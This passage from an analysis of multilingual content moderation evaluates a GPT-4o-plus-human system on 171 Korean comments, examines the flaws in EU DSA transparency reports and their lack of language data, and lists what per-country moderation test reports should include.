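The researchers tested the system on 171 Korean comments that they chose because judging them required cultural understanding. The labels were for offensiveness, which is broader than hate speech. Two moderators were from Indonesia and one was from Germany.

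| Comments | Number | GPT-4o alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the model | 143 | 72% | 78% |
| Sent to people | 28 | 67% | 75% |
| All | 171 | 71% | 78% |

The system got about 12 more comments right than GPT-4o alone. The model decided roughly nine of these, so the notes and the vote among three runs probably helped more than the human moderators did. The paper's table lists GPT-4o's accuracy alone on the 28 difficult comments as 67%. The text gives it as 43%, which would make the human contribution look much larger, but that figure matches the worst of the three runs with notes. With 171 comments, the margin of error on the 78% is about six points.

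People had to read only 16% of the comments, but the three runs agreed on a wrong answer for 31 of the rest, which no person then saw. For 14 of these, all three Korean annotators had agreed on the label, so a Korean moderator would probably have caught the mistake. A platform that used this system could have local moderators check a random sample of the answers on which all three runs agreed.

The three outsiders averaged 73% on the 28 difficult comments, below the Korean annotators' 89%, although the Korean figure covers a whole dataset of mostly easier comments. The experiment therefore does not show that outsiders with notes can replace local moderators. The approach is most promising where a platform cannot find enough local moderators.

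### What platforms publish by language

Platforms have the posts, decisions and staff records that outside researchers lack. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish some of this information. According to the European Commission, this includes the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break down accuracy and moderation staff by official EU language. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, includes separate data files on automated moderation and human resources.

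Since 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their transparency reports. The first of these reports cover the second half of that year, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents them as a way to compare platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large platforms and found problems in all of them. Some platforms used different procedures for their reports and for the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions, so the two sources gave contrasting information. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Its owner, Google, complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users.

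According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August. Those reports may have corrected some of these problems.

Outsiders still can't check whether the platforms' decisions were right. The eight platforms sent 630 million records to the EU's database in the second half of 2025. The records describe each decision but do not identify the post, so nobody outside the platform can relabel the posts. Researchers also can't reliably sort the records by language. *Trading nuance for scale?* notes that the Act does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderated. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of them social networks, reported it.

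Hate speech that a platform misses is even harder to check, because there is no record of a decision. Twitter's report for the second half of 2021 listed hate speech among the categories it acted on most often. But when Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample of September 2022 tweets five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. They could check because Twitter gave researchers broad access to its data at the time.

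European reports also leave out much of the world. They don't have to cover Hindi or Swahili, and a figure for English in the EU is weak evidence about posts from Nigeria.

### What to report for each country

Published tests often omit results that a platform would need. Of the 27 safety tests that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, seven did not measure false alarms at all, and 18 made no allowance for dialects or mixed languages. For each country, a test report should state:

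- where the posts came from, how the researchers chose them, and how many were hateful
- which standard the labels follow, who the annotators were, and how often they agreed
- the exact model and prompts, the number of runs, and the share of unusable answers
- recall and the false positive rate, with margins of error, for each main language or dialect
- the precision to expect at the platform's real prevalence
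- how well a local person scores on the same posts
- how many posts moderators would have to read to find one hateful post
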